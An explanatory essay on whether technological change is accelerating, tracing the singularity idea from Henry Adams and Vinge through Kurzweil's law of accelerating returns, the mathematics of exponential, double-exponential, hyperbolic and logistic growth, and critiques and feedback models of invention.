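# Is technological change accelerating? The singularity thesis and the evidence that progress is uneven

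## What is claimed, and the growth curves behind it

Accelerating change is the idea that technology develops at an ever faster pace, and that the acceleration is itself increasing. Proponents often add that this makes the future harder to predict, until a point many of them call the singularity, when change becomes so fast or strange that it transforms human affairs. Critics reply that all growth eventually levels off, that progress has already slowed, or that a few technologies advance quickly while others stall or fail.

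The two sides can easily talk past each other. "Accelerating" has several meanings that differ mathematically, and "singularity" has more.

### From Adams to Vinge

The idea is older than computers. The American historian Henry Adams set it out in 1904, in a chapter of his autobiography called *A Law of Acceleration*. He measured progress by the world's coal output, counted as usable power, which he estimated had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against ocean steamers. In 1905 a passenger could cross the Atlantic on a steamer of 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure for every decade back to 1835 gave 234 horsepower, which he thought accurate enough.

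Adams had no statistics for the years before about 1820. For the eighteenth century he suggested a doubling time of fifty years, or perhaps twenty-five, arguing that "theory may assume what it likes" until the experts agree. By his own figures, coal power grew at a constant percentage rate in the nineteenth century, so his claim that the rate itself had risen depends on the eighteenth-century doubling time, which he chose for convenience.

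He went further in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay dated January 1909 and printed in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He divided history into phases of thought and supposed that thought in each phase moves at the square of its speed in the phase before. He applied the rule in reverse to durations, so that each phase lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. He gave the Mechanical Phase 300 years, from 1600 to 1900. Squaring 300 gave 90,000 years for the preceding Religious Phase. Taking square roots gave an Electric Phase of about seventeen and a half years, ending in 1917, and then an Ethereal Phase of about four years, which would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". He added that if the Mechanical Phase ran a century longer, the end would come in about 2025. The arithmetic is correct apart from some rounding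 (the square root of 300 is nearer 17.3). He left open what would happen at the limit, perhaps a very long stationary period or perhaps a change as surprising as that of water into vapour.

The rule has a worse problem than its dates. It takes a square root, so its result depends on the unit of time, and history gives no reason to prefer years. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so if Adams had counted in months, he would have given the Electric Phase five years. Counting in decades would have led him to give it fifty-five years.

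The word "singularity" comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, as recalled by his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In the obituary *John von Neumann* (1958), Ulam described a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which gave the appearance of "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people had known them. This one undated sentence is the only record of the conversation, and it directly follows von Neumann's worry that people might one day stop caring about science. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for instance by going to infinity, but Ulam did not record whether von Neumann meant anything so exact.

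Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the term "singularity". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry traces it to a short piece he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, which compared the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence to the impenetrable centre of a black hole. He was complaining partly as a novelist, because he could no longer set a believable story more than a century ahead unless he put a nuclear war in between to slow progress.

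*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) defined the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also noted that von Neumann seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody would properly absorb. "Singularity" now referred to both a speed of change and a particular cause of change.

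### What "accelerating" can mean

Let A be some quantity that measures technology. Someone who calls its growth "accelerating" might mean that A grows by a larger amount each year, by a constant percentage, or by a rising percentage, or that A approaches infinity at a finite date.

The weakest of these claims is that the absolute amount of change increases each year. A quantity that grows as the square of time always satisfies it, even though its percentage growth keeps falling. Such a quantity rises by 21% between years 10 and 11, and by 2% between years 100 and 101.

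Anything that grows by a constant percentage, which is exponential growth, speeds up at an increasing rate. A deposit of 100 at 5% interest earns 5.00 in the first year, 5.25 in the second and 5.51 in the third. The gains rise, and the amounts by which they rise (0.25, then 0.26) rise too. If A grows as e^(kt), its slope is kA, the rate of change of the slope is k²A, and the next derivative is k³A, all of which grow without limit. "The speeding-up is itself speeding up" therefore describes any savings account with a fixed interest rate, so it can't be what sets the history of technology apart.

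The distinctive claim is that the percentage growth rate rises, so that doubling times get shorter. This is superexponential growth, and it is the only sense in which "acceleration of acceleration" adds anything to plain compounding. It matters whether the rate rises once or keeps rising, because growth after a single rise is still exponential. The economists Trammell and Korinek, in *Economic growth under transformative AI*, list a permanent step up in the growth rate separately from a continuous acceleration. Their example of a step is the Industrial Revolution, which raised global growth from near zero to more than two percent a year.

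Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, divide continuous acceleration into a "Type I" explosion, in which growth rates increase without bound but remain finite at every moment, and a "Type II" explosion, in which output becomes infinite in finite time.

### Four curves

Most arguments about acceleration use one of four curves. Suppose each starts at 1 and at first grows by 5% a year, compounded continuously.

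- Exponential: A = e^(gt), where g is the growth rate. The rate stays at 5%.
- Double exponential: A = e^((g/c)(e^(ct) − 1)). The growth rate starts at g and itself grows exponentially at rate c. In the table it doubles every ten years.
- Hyperbolic: A = T/(T − t). The growth rate is 1/(T − t), so a 5% start fixes T, the date of infinity, at year 20.
- Logistic, or S-curve: A = K/(1 + (K − 1)e^(−rt)), where K is a ceiling, here 10. The growth rate is r(1 − A/K), which shrinks as A nears the ceiling.

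| Year | Exponential | Double exponential | Hyperbolic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 1.35 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 2.06 | 2.00 | 1.62 |
| 19 | 2.59 | 7.18 | 20.00 | 2.42 |
| 40 | 7.39 | about 50,000 | none (infinite at year 20) | 5.06 |

After five years, the highest and lowest figures differ by about 5%, which is too little to tell the curves apart with ordinary noisy data. At year 10, the double exponential is slightly ahead of the hyperbola, although the hyperbola becomes infinite at year 20.

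In the logistic column, absolute gains increase until about year 40, when the total reaches half its ceiling. The percentage growth rate falls from the first day, dropping from 5% to 2.8% over the same period. Those forty years can therefore be correctly described as acceleration if we measure absolute gains, or as a slowdown if we measure the percentage rate.

The double exponential and the hyperbola differ in how quickly their doubling times shrink. The hyperbola takes 10 years to double, then 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on. The total never passes 20 years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 20. The double exponential takes 9.7 years, then 5.8, 4.1 and 3.2. These intervals also shrink, but so slowly that their sum has no limit, so the curve never reaches infinity.

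A common equation in growth economics obscures this difference. It sets the yearly gain in A equal to k times A^r. If r is below 1, growth is slower than exponential (when r is one half, A grows as the square of time). If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic and A becomes infinite at a finite date, so in this family of equations all superexponential growth ends in a singularity.

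The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this is an artefact of the formula. Let the yearly gain be any function f(A). A small increase dA then takes time dA/f(A), and adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the time until the singularity, if the sum is finite. The sum is finite when f(A) is A^1.01 but infinite when f(A) is A log A, which also grows faster than A. In the second case, A follows a double exponential. Ord also gives an example that would mislead most readers of a chart: a capability that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. This growth is superexponential, but if the pattern continues, the curve is e^(0.05t²), which stays finite at every point in time.

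In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Anders Sandberg found few people, if any, who think infinite progress in finite time is plausible. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of a singularity, has preferred the double exponential for this reason, and Aghion and colleagues accordingly read him as predicting a Type I explosion. Their reading of Vinge as predicting a Type II explosion is more doubtful. Vinge did write of successive intelligences arriving on shorter and shorter time scales, but he gave no equation, and his own phrase was "exponential runaway".

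Some researchers still defend models in which growth becomes infinite. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) favours defining the singularity as infinity at a finite date, because this is less ambiguous than the alternatives. It adds that such a model may describe growth well over a limited interval even if it fails outside it. Sandberg similarly argues that a hyperbola can fit the data until some factor left out of the model takes over. That seems fair, but it also means that an infinity in the model is not evidence that actual growth will become infinite.

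A few decades of data and a few thousand years of data could also support different growth curves without either curve being wrong. *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, by the systems theorist Francis Heylighen, describes innovation as exponential in the short term and superexponential, possibly hyperbolic, over the long term.

### It depends what one measures

All of this took A for granted. The number of transistors on a chip grew roughly exponentially for decades, so its logarithm grew linearly, by roughly the same amount each year. Both descriptions are equally correct. Which one matters depends on whether going from a million transistors to two million is as big a change as going from a billion to two billion, or only a thousandth as big, and we can't determine that by counting transistors.

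Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose progress looks roughly linear on the Elo scale, the usual rating system for players. But Elo is in effect the logarithm of a player's strength, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. Measured by strength, the same programs have improved exponentially.

Taking logarithms turns an exponential into a straight line and a double exponential into something very close to an ordinary exponential. A hyperbola still goes to infinity at the same date, because when a quantity goes to infinity, its logarithm does too. So the most extreme claim, that a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date, doesn't depend on the scale, but whether percentage growth is rising can. This is awkward for the acceleration thesis, whose distinctive claim is that percentage growth is rising. Anyone who makes that claim has to name the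 measure and give some reason to care about it over its logarithm.

METR, a group that tests AI systems, reports a "time horizon", which rates a system by how long the tasks it can complete would take a skilled person. Ord thinks this popular gauge of AI progress behaves somewhat like the average time a machine runs before it fails. If engineers remove every cause of failure, that average becomes infinite, but only because the machine is now 100% reliable. Similarly, an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of task in METR's test, not infinite intelligence or even human-level ability at things the test leaves out.

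Technological change as a whole is harder to measure than progress in chess or chips, because it has no natural unit. Adams used coal, and others have used the number of major inventions, computing power per dollar, or economic output. These measure different things, and there is no reason to expect them all to follow the same curve.

### What "singularity" can mean

Sandberg collected nine meanings of "technological singularity" from the literature. Two concern speed. In one, technology grows exponentially or faster, alongside economic and social change, and in the other, progress becomes infinite at a finite date. Two more describe a feedback loop, in which better technology speeds up the development of technology, or smarter systems build still smarter ones. Some writers simply mean the arrival of superintelligence, an intellect far beyond that of humans, and others mean a limit on prediction.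 The remaining three meanings are a shift to a new form of organisation, comparable to the evolution of multicellular life; a crisis caused by growing complexity and interconnection; and the midpoint of an S-curve, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow down.

These meanings can't all describe the same event. On the S-curve meaning, the singularity is the moment when acceleration ends. Some of the meanings don't require acceleration at all. Sandberg describes a case, taken from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which machine intelligence rises in a straight line from far below the human level while human intelligence stays constant. Observers who notice differences mainly near their own level see almost no change for years, then a sudden leap as machine intelligence crosses the human range.

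*The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) attributes three features to every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century: superintelligence, acceleration, and a discontinuity, or turning point, in human history. This claim depends on the word "careful", because the S-curve meaning doesn't require superintelligence and the straight-line case has no acceleration beyond what observers perceive.

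Yudkowsky's classification is more useful than Sandberg's because it separates arguments rather than definitions. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit he helped found, he describes three schools and gives each a modest "core claim" and a bolder "strong claim".

The accelerating change school, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky places Ray Kurzweil, holds that people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, and that this is too little because technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. The school's strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so people can predict fairly precisely when future inventions will arrive.

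The core claim of Vinge's event horizon school is that minds smarter than humans will make the future different in kind. Its stronger claim is that nobody can say anything about that future in advance.

The intelligence explosion school goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, and Yudkowsky counts himself in it. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. Its strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, until the process reaches physical limits.

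Yudkowsky complained that people mix the three schools together. He argued that their core claims support one another, while their strong claims tend to contradict one another, especially about how much anyone can predict. He also dismissed the S-curve midpoint as a definition without a supporting argument. On his account, even the accelerating change school's strong claim requires only a smooth exponential, which grows at a constant percentage rate, whereas Kurzweil and others assert that the rate itself is rising.

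People disagree about which growth curve to expect, and about whether technology follows a single curve at all. Kurzweil holds that the percentage growth rate itself rises, because each stage of technology builds the tools for the next. Followers of Good emphasize one feedback loop, in which machines speed up the invention of new machines. Theodore Modis, a physicist who studies S-curves, expects growth to level off. Some economists think progress has already slowed, judging by how much research and new technology now add to output. A different objection applies to every column of the table. Computing may advance quickly while other technologies improve slowly or fail, in which case a single growth rate for "technology" would average things that have little to do with one another.

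## Kurzweil's case: a law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who developed early text-recognition software, has made the fullest argument that technology's percentage growth rate rises over time. He set it out in the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which opens by arguing that most forecasters assume the present pace of change will continue, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line. One of his examples is the Human Genome Project. When it began, critics calculated that reading the genome at the speed then possible would take thousands of years, but the fifteen-year project finished slightly ahead of schedule.

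### The premises

Kurzweil starts from the idea that evolution, in which he includes technology, uses the products of each stage to build the next. DNA gave living things a record of earlier biological "experiments", so later evolution went faster. Engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand. By 2004, when a later summary, *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, appeared, they were using computers to work out many details of the next generation's design.

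Kurzweil concluded that the "order" in an evolutionary process grows exponentially. He defined order as how well information fits a purpose, such as survival, but gave no unit for it. Anyone checking this part of the law must therefore first choose a stand-in, such as computing speed per dollar.

As computers become more cost-effective, people also devote more resources to them. Kurzweil held that this makes the exponential growth rate itself grow exponentially.

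Kurzweil calls a method of solving a problem a paradigm, and he accepts that no single paradigm can keep progress accelerating indefinitely. Each one follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its limits. In 2001 he expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide.

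In Kurzweil's account, the overall trend continues because a new paradigm takes over when the old one is exhausted. As a paradigm matures, he said, investors put research money into possible successors, one of which is usually already selling in some niche. In the 1950s, for example, engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could no longer make them smaller and still maintain a vacuum. By then, around 1960, transistors had a strong market in portable radios.

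In Kurzweil's argument, tools that build better tools would produce exponential growth, and growing resources make the growth rate rise. If new paradigms did not replace old ones, computing would follow a single S-curve and level off.

Critics often object that exponential growth ends when resources run out, as when rabbits in a new habitat exhaust their food. Kurzweil replied that evolution draws on two "relatively unbounded" resources: its own growing order and the "chaos" of its surroundings, which in technology means human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepted that matter and energy limit how much intelligence can exist, but he didn't expect to approach those limits in this century. His reply addresses the supply of ideas better than the supply of money, factories or researchers, and his mathematical model depends on money.

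### Forty-nine machines

Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how many instructions per second each performed per $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The machines belong to five paradigms: electromechanical calculators, relay computers, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the integrated circuits.

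Kurzweil's line bends upwards on the chart's logarithmic scale, where ordinary exponential growth would be a straight line. Price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 (26% a year), every two years between 1950 and 1966 (41%), and every year by about 2000 (100%). This is superexponential growth, so the chart supports Kurzweil's claim that progress does more than compound at a constant rate.

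The evidence on computing still covers only one kind of machine over one century. The science writer Adam Becker (2025), in *Machines of Loving Grace*, objects that Kurzweil left out the abacus, the ancient Antikythera mechanism and Charles Babbage's analytical engine, which don't fit the trend. The omission hardly weakens the case that computing sped up after 1900. It matters more if the explanation is meant to be a law that has operated since the first living cells, because such a law should have applied to the abacus too. Kurzweil's partial answer is that a thousand years ago exponential trends were still so flat that they looked like no trend at all. If so, data from that period can't help to confirm a trend.

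### Twenty thousand years of progress

Kurzweil claimed that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of progress in 2000. He derived this figure from the single assumption that the overall rate of technical progress doubles every ten years.

If the rate of progress in 2000 is one year of progress per calendar year and doubles every decade, it reaches two by 2010, four by 2020 and 1,024 by 2100. If we credit each decade with the rate it reaches at its end, the century's total is 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024), or 20,460 years of progress. By the same method, the first decade brings 20 years of progress, the second 40, and the first half of the third another 40, so a century of progress takes 25 calendar years, which is also Kurzweil's figure.

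But the rate reaches those values only at the end of each decade. If it rises smoothly, the total is the integral of 2^(t/10) from 0 to 100, which is (10/ln 2) × 1,023, or about 14,800 years of progress. The first century's worth then takes 30 years.

| How to credit each decade | Progress in the 21st century | Time for a century of progress | Progress in the 20th century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at its end | 20,460 years | 25 years | 20 years |
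| Continuous growth | about 14,800 years | 30 years | 14 years |
| Rate at its start | 10,230 years | 34 years | 10 years |

The choice of method makes little difference to the argument, since 14,800 years of progress in a century would be about as astonishing as 20,460. In every row, the twenty-first century brings 1,024 times as much progress as the twentieth. In 2001, Kurzweil estimated that the twentieth century had brought 25 years of progress. In 2004, he gave a figure of 20 years, which matches his method.

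More surprisingly, the calculation assumes that the rate of progress doubles every decade, which is constant growth of 7.2% a year. Kurzweil said in the same passage that the acceleration is itself growing exponentially, but he left this out of the calculation.

He also used the result to correct other people's forecasts. A Nobel laureate on a panel had said that self-replicating nanomachines were a hundred years away. Kurzweil answered that this was reasonable at the current rate of progress, but that a hundred years of such progress would take only 25. This conversion is valid only if the laureate had assumed a constant rate, because otherwise Kurzweil was counting some of the acceleration twice.

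The meaning of a "year of progress" is also unclear. Kurzweil measures progress by paradigm shifts, such as the spread of mobile phones and the web, and thinks that around 2000 each took a few years. If a shift takes three years in 2000 and that time halves every decade, a shift takes about one day in 2100. People couldn't adopt a new technology that quickly, and Kurzweil agrees that "unenhanced" humans couldn't keep up. He expects mostly non-biological intelligence to produce this progress. He imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than scientists today, for whom a year would be like a millennium.

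Kurzweil's figure of 20,000 years of progress depends on machines taking over research, as well as on an extrapolation from history. With continuous growth, three quarters of the century's progress comes after 2080, and he assumes machines will be doing the research by then.

### The equations

Kurzweil also offered a mathematical model of computing. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, V the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and N the total spending on computation. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to all the computation people pay for:

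V = c1·W

dW/dt = c2·N·V

Putting the first equation into the second gives dW/dt = c1·c2·N·W. The percentage growth rate of knowledge is therefore c1·c2·N, which depends only on spending. With constant spending, knowledge grows exponentially. Kurzweil assumed that spending itself grows exponentially, as N = N0·e^(ct). If g stands for the initial growth rate, c1·c2·N0, the solution is

W = W0·e^((g/c)(e^(ct) − 1)).

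This is a true double exponential.

In 2001 Kurzweil printed a different solution, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), and called it a double exponential. But raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so this is only Ca·e^(kt²), with k constant. Its growth rate, 2kt, rises by the same amount each year, whereas a double exponential's growth rate rises by the same percentage. The solution would be right if spending rose in a straight line from zero. Sandberg repeated the mistake in his review of singularity models, giving the solution as exp(Ct²) and also calling it a double exponential. By then Kurzweil had printed the correct form, apart from a constant factor, in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), the appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*.

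The error didn't affect his forecasts, because he took those from a separate formula that he had fitted to the twentieth-century machines. If S is calculations per second per $1,000, the formula is

log10(S) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

This is also a true double exponential. Its doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.8 in 1930, 2.0 in 1958 and 1.2 in 2000, fairly close to the three, two and one years that Kurzweil reported.

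Kurzweil estimated that a human brain performs 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. By his formula, $1,000 buys that much computing around 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains around 2049. Without the second level of growth, if computing had simply kept growing at the formula's rate for 2000, the first date would be about four years later and the second about eighteen. The dates also depend on which calculations are counted. From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil counted the simple calculations of a neural network, which he thought were at least a hundred times cheaper than ordinary ones. By his own estimate, a factor of a hundred shifts the dates by up to about six years.

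The model's second level of growth comes entirely from the assumption that spending on computers grows exponentially without end. That spending can't outgrow the whole economy forever. If it levelled off, the model would go back to ordinary exponential growth, and if it fell, growth would slow.

Growth rates also may not rise in proportion to spending. Becker cites economists at Stanford and MIT who found that research effort on semiconductors rose eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. If the growth rate were proportional to effort, the doubling time should have shrunk to about six weeks. The discrepancy is very large, though the test is inexact because Kurzweil's N is total spending on computation and his V is price-performance.

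Sandberg also questions the assumption that spending grows at a steady rate independent of technology, since better technology presumably enriches the economy that pays for it. Suppose that spending N rises in proportion to knowledge W, so that N = bW. Then dW/dt = kW², where k = c1·c2·b, and the solution is W = W0/(1 − k·W0·t). This is hyperbolic growth, and W reaches infinity at t = 1/(k·W0). Growth is still hyperbolic if spending rises as any positive power of knowledge, however small, because the exponent of W in the equation for dW/dt is then above 1.

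This is awkward for Kurzweil, whose premise was that success attracts resources. Taken literally, that premise makes spending, N, depend on V, and hence on W. He gets a double exponential only because his equation makes spending depend on the date alone.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, Kurzweil rejected the alternative because it is "hard to imagine infinite knowledge" when matter and energy are apparently finite. He preferred dW/dt = W + W ln W, which keeps the double exponential, and justified it using the value of networks. If the internet doubles in size, its value to each user less than doubles, perhaps growing as the logarithm of its size, so a network with n users has a total value of about n log n.

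That leaves very little room for error, since Sandberg shows that squaring the logarithm in an equation of this kind is enough to make growth reach infinity in finite time again. Finite matter and energy are also a poor reason to choose the double exponential, because it too would eventually exceed any finite limit. A better reason is that it fitted the computing data Kurzweil had.

### What changed in 2024

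In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the law and his date for the singularity, around 2045. He still uses "singularity" as a metaphor and doesn't expect infinite rates of change. He still expects computing to improve after transistors reach their physical limits.

Kurzweil now states the law more narrowly, though. In 2001 he applied it to "all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". In the introduction to the 2024 book, he says only that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design. The narrower version is easier to defend, but it's hard to see how the restriction to information technologies follows from the original premises. Aircraft engineers also use the latest tools to design the next generation of aircraft, so feedback from better tools can't by itself explain why returns would accelerate in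 computing and not in aviation.

The main chart has changed too. It runs from 1939 to 2023, and Kurzweil describes the trend as a "roughly straight line" on a logarithmic scale, which means plain exponential growth. He reports that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005. That is a doubling about every sixteen months, slower than the yearly doubling he reported in 2001. His 2001 formula gives an increase of roughly 200,000 times over the same years.

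### An exponential has no bend

In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006), the technology writer Kevin Kelly objected that an exponential curve has no special moment at which it turns upwards. On ordinary axes, the right-hand end of the curve looks almost vertical wherever the graph stops. If the graph is extended by ten years, the part that looked vertical flattens out and the new end looks vertical instead. Someone drawing such a graph in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then.

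The objection applies to a story Kurzweil likes to tell, in which the inventor of chess asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square of the board, two on the second, four on the third, doubling on each square. The emperor can supply the first half of the board but not the second. Kurzweil noted that computers had gone through slightly more than 32 doublings since the Second World War, which put them just into the second half. But every square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together, so each in turn looks like the start of explosive growth, and the halfway point is significant only because a chessboard has 64 squares.

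Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded that an exponential looks the same everywhere and that the singularity is not a discrete event, but argued that growth becomes transformative when it reaches certain levels. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists took an interest. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million, an increase that looks identical on a logarithmic chart but had far greater consequences.

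This seems right to the extent that absolute levels matter. But then the date of the singularity has to come from a theory about which level matters, such as how much computing it takes to match a brain, because the shape of the curve doesn't determine that level. Kurzweil also has to give up his 2001 description of the singularity as "the nearly vertical phase of exponential growth", since no exponential has such a phase.

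Kelly's objection is weaker against the other curves. A hyperbola goes to infinity at a specific date, and a double exponential's doubling times shrink, so one can at least name the year when it first doubles within a month. Kurzweil could have made this reply, but it wouldn't have supported much of a rupture, because by his 2001 formula computing per dollar still takes about eight months to double in 2045.

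### The complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed the idea that each stage speeds up the next. They argued that a singularity requires software as well as fast hardware, and that creating the software requires a deep scientific understanding of cognition. Such understanding gets harder to achieve as it advances, because researchers need increasingly specialised knowledge and have to extend their theories in more complex ways. Allen and Greaves call this the complexity brake. They added that major breakthroughs don't arrive on schedule.

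Tools can improve while problems get harder, so whether progress accelerates depends on which happens faster. Tsu-Jae King Liu, a Berkeley engineer and Intel board member, made a similar point about chips when she told Becker she thinks Kurzweil's law is too simple, because complexity also increases exponentially as technology advances.

A week after Allen's article, Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*. Allen had cited only the 2001 essay, so had not answered the book's arguments. Kurzweil had summarised one of these arguments in his reply to Kelly. The genome contains the brain's design and compresses to only 30 to 100 million bytes. He inferred that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain.

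If correct, this limits how complicated the design can be, but not how long it takes to understand. A short set of instructions can be extremely hard to interpret, particularly when they act through the growth of an embryo. Kurzweil also expected brain scanning to help. In 2005 he wrote that the resolution of non-invasive scanners was doubling about every year, but Becker reports that in 2024 the best resolution for living human brains was not appreciably better than in 2000.

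Allen and Greaves were wrong, however, about what progress in AI would require. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three routes to the necessary software: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating an equivalent from scratch. Large language models such as GPT-4 have since passed bar exams and written computer code, and building them didn't require a deep understanding of human cognition. The brake may well slow neuroscience, but AI developers have largely avoided it.

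### Could a new paradigm fail to arrive?

The succession of paradigms is the hardest premise to test. When Moore's law slows down, a critic sees the end of exponential growth, but Kurzweil can interpret the slowdown as an old paradigm maturing while pressure builds for the next. If every slowdown can be explained as a gap between paradigms, slowdowns cannot be evidence against the law of accelerating returns.

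In his reply to Kelly, Kurzweil wrote that anyone who extends an exponential trend must make sure that the paradigms needed to support it are available and "will not saturate". He also holds that a new paradigm is generally working in some niche before the old one reaches its limit. This premise fails for a technology, at least for the time being, if the current technique has levelled off and nothing in niche use is ready to replace it.

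In 2001 Kurzweil expected three-dimensional computing to succeed integrated circuits, and he gave carbon nanotubes as a leading example. Becker notes that nanotube computing hasn't succeeded so far. But chipmakers now stack silicon transistors, and Liu told Becker that this will keep the number of transistors on a chip growing exponentially until the end of the decade. Kurzweil had also listed three-dimensional silicon as a candidate, along with optical, DNA and quantum computing.

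Chips with stacked layers can therefore be counted either as the sixth paradigm or as an extension of the fifth. Kurzweil's definition of a paradigm, "a method or approach to solving a problem", is too loose to settle which. A better test would be a prediction that could be proved wrong whatever technology computers use, such as that computing per dollar will double at least every two years, averaged over any decade.

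In transport, a succession of this kind did stop. Becker gives the example of the top speed at which people have travelled. Steam trains matched the horse by 1830, and cars, aircraft and rockets followed. In May 1969 the crew of Apollo 10 reached 24,816 miles per hour on their way back from the Moon, and when Becker wrote, nobody had gone faster. Kurzweil's explanation of why successors appear, that investors look for a new paradigm when the old one matures, ought to apply to vehicles as well, though he could reply that rockets aren't an information technology. An optimist in 1969 could have pointed to four successful changes of paradigm, from horse to train to car to aircraft to rocket, the same number as between Kurzweil's five paradigms of computing.

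## The case from feedback: tools and machines that speed up invention

Kurzweil argued largely from a trend in past machines. Another case for acceleration rests on a feedback loop, in which each invention makes further invention easier. This case doesn't need a historical trend, because the loop could speed up progress even after a long period of steady growth if an important part of it has only recently begun to work.

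### Inventions made from earlier inventions

The economist Brian Arthur proposed that new technologies arise mainly as combinations of existing ones. Ten inventions form 45 possible pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If a fixed share of pairs leads to something new each year, doubling the stock of inventions roughly quadruples the rate of invention.

Solé, Amor and Valverde (2014), in *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, wrote this as dN/dt = μN², where N is the number of inventions and μ is the rate at which pairs succeed. The solution is a hyperbola. They fitted a slightly more flexible version to the later part of the US patent record, and in that fit the number of patents becomes infinite in 2027. The total in 2026 should then be nearly twelve times the total in 2010, but actual growth has been far smaller. The fit was also fragile because patents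 grew roughly exponentially during the industrial revolution, then more slowly than exponentially until late in the twentieth century.

The model is more useful for showing when combination leads to a singularity. Suppose each invention combines k earlier ones, and the use of an invention declines with its age as a power law with exponent γ, where γ is below 1. The rate of invention is then proportional to N^(k(1−γ)), where N is the number of inventions so far. N reaches infinity at a finite date only if k is greater than 1/(1 − γ). If inventions combine pairs (k = 2), γ must be below one half.

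If an invention's use declines exponentially with its age, there is no singularity for any k. Old inventions drop out of use, so inventors always have about the same number of recent ones to combine. Growth looks hyperbolic at first but later becomes linear.

That result depends on measuring an invention's age by the number of later inventions, as Solé and colleagues did, rather than in years. Suppose a fixed fraction δ of inventions goes out of use each year, and let S be the number still in use. Then dS/dt = μS² − δS, and S still reaches infinity in a finite time if it starts above δ/μ. Above that threshold, obsolescence prevents the explosion only if faster invention also makes old inventions obsolete sooner.

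### Good's and Vinge's arguments

The feedback loop could be stronger if inventions made the inventor better at inventing. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers traces this argument to a 1965 article by I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that if the machine was docile enough to tell people how to control it, they would never need to invent anything again. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine in the twentieth century.

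Good's premises don't establish his conclusion. Even if every machine designs a better successor, the gains may shrink. If the first successor is 10% better, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the machines never exceed about 1.21 times the starting level. Good also didn't specify how long each round of design would take.

Vinge (1993) extended the argument beyond AI in *Technological Singularity*. He thought that greater-than-human intelligence could also come from large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He expected progress driven by such intelligence to be much faster and to include the creation of still more intelligent beings in even less time.

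Vinge supported this by comparing people with natural selection. People solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine what would happen instead of testing every design in the world. He expected machines that run such simulations much faster to bring a comparable jump. He also thought fear would not stop the process, because every advance in automation gives a competitive advantage to whoever adopts it.

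But a feedback loop that only made machines think faster might stall at problems that need a better kind of mind. Vinge himself doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would arrive at any human insight. He too relied on a historical trend to predict when the loop would start. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years because computer hardware had improved steadily for decades.

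### How strong the feedback has to be

In the earlier growth equation, dA/dt = c·A^φ, the exponent φ measures the strength of the feedback. A reaches infinity at a finite date only if φ is greater than 1.

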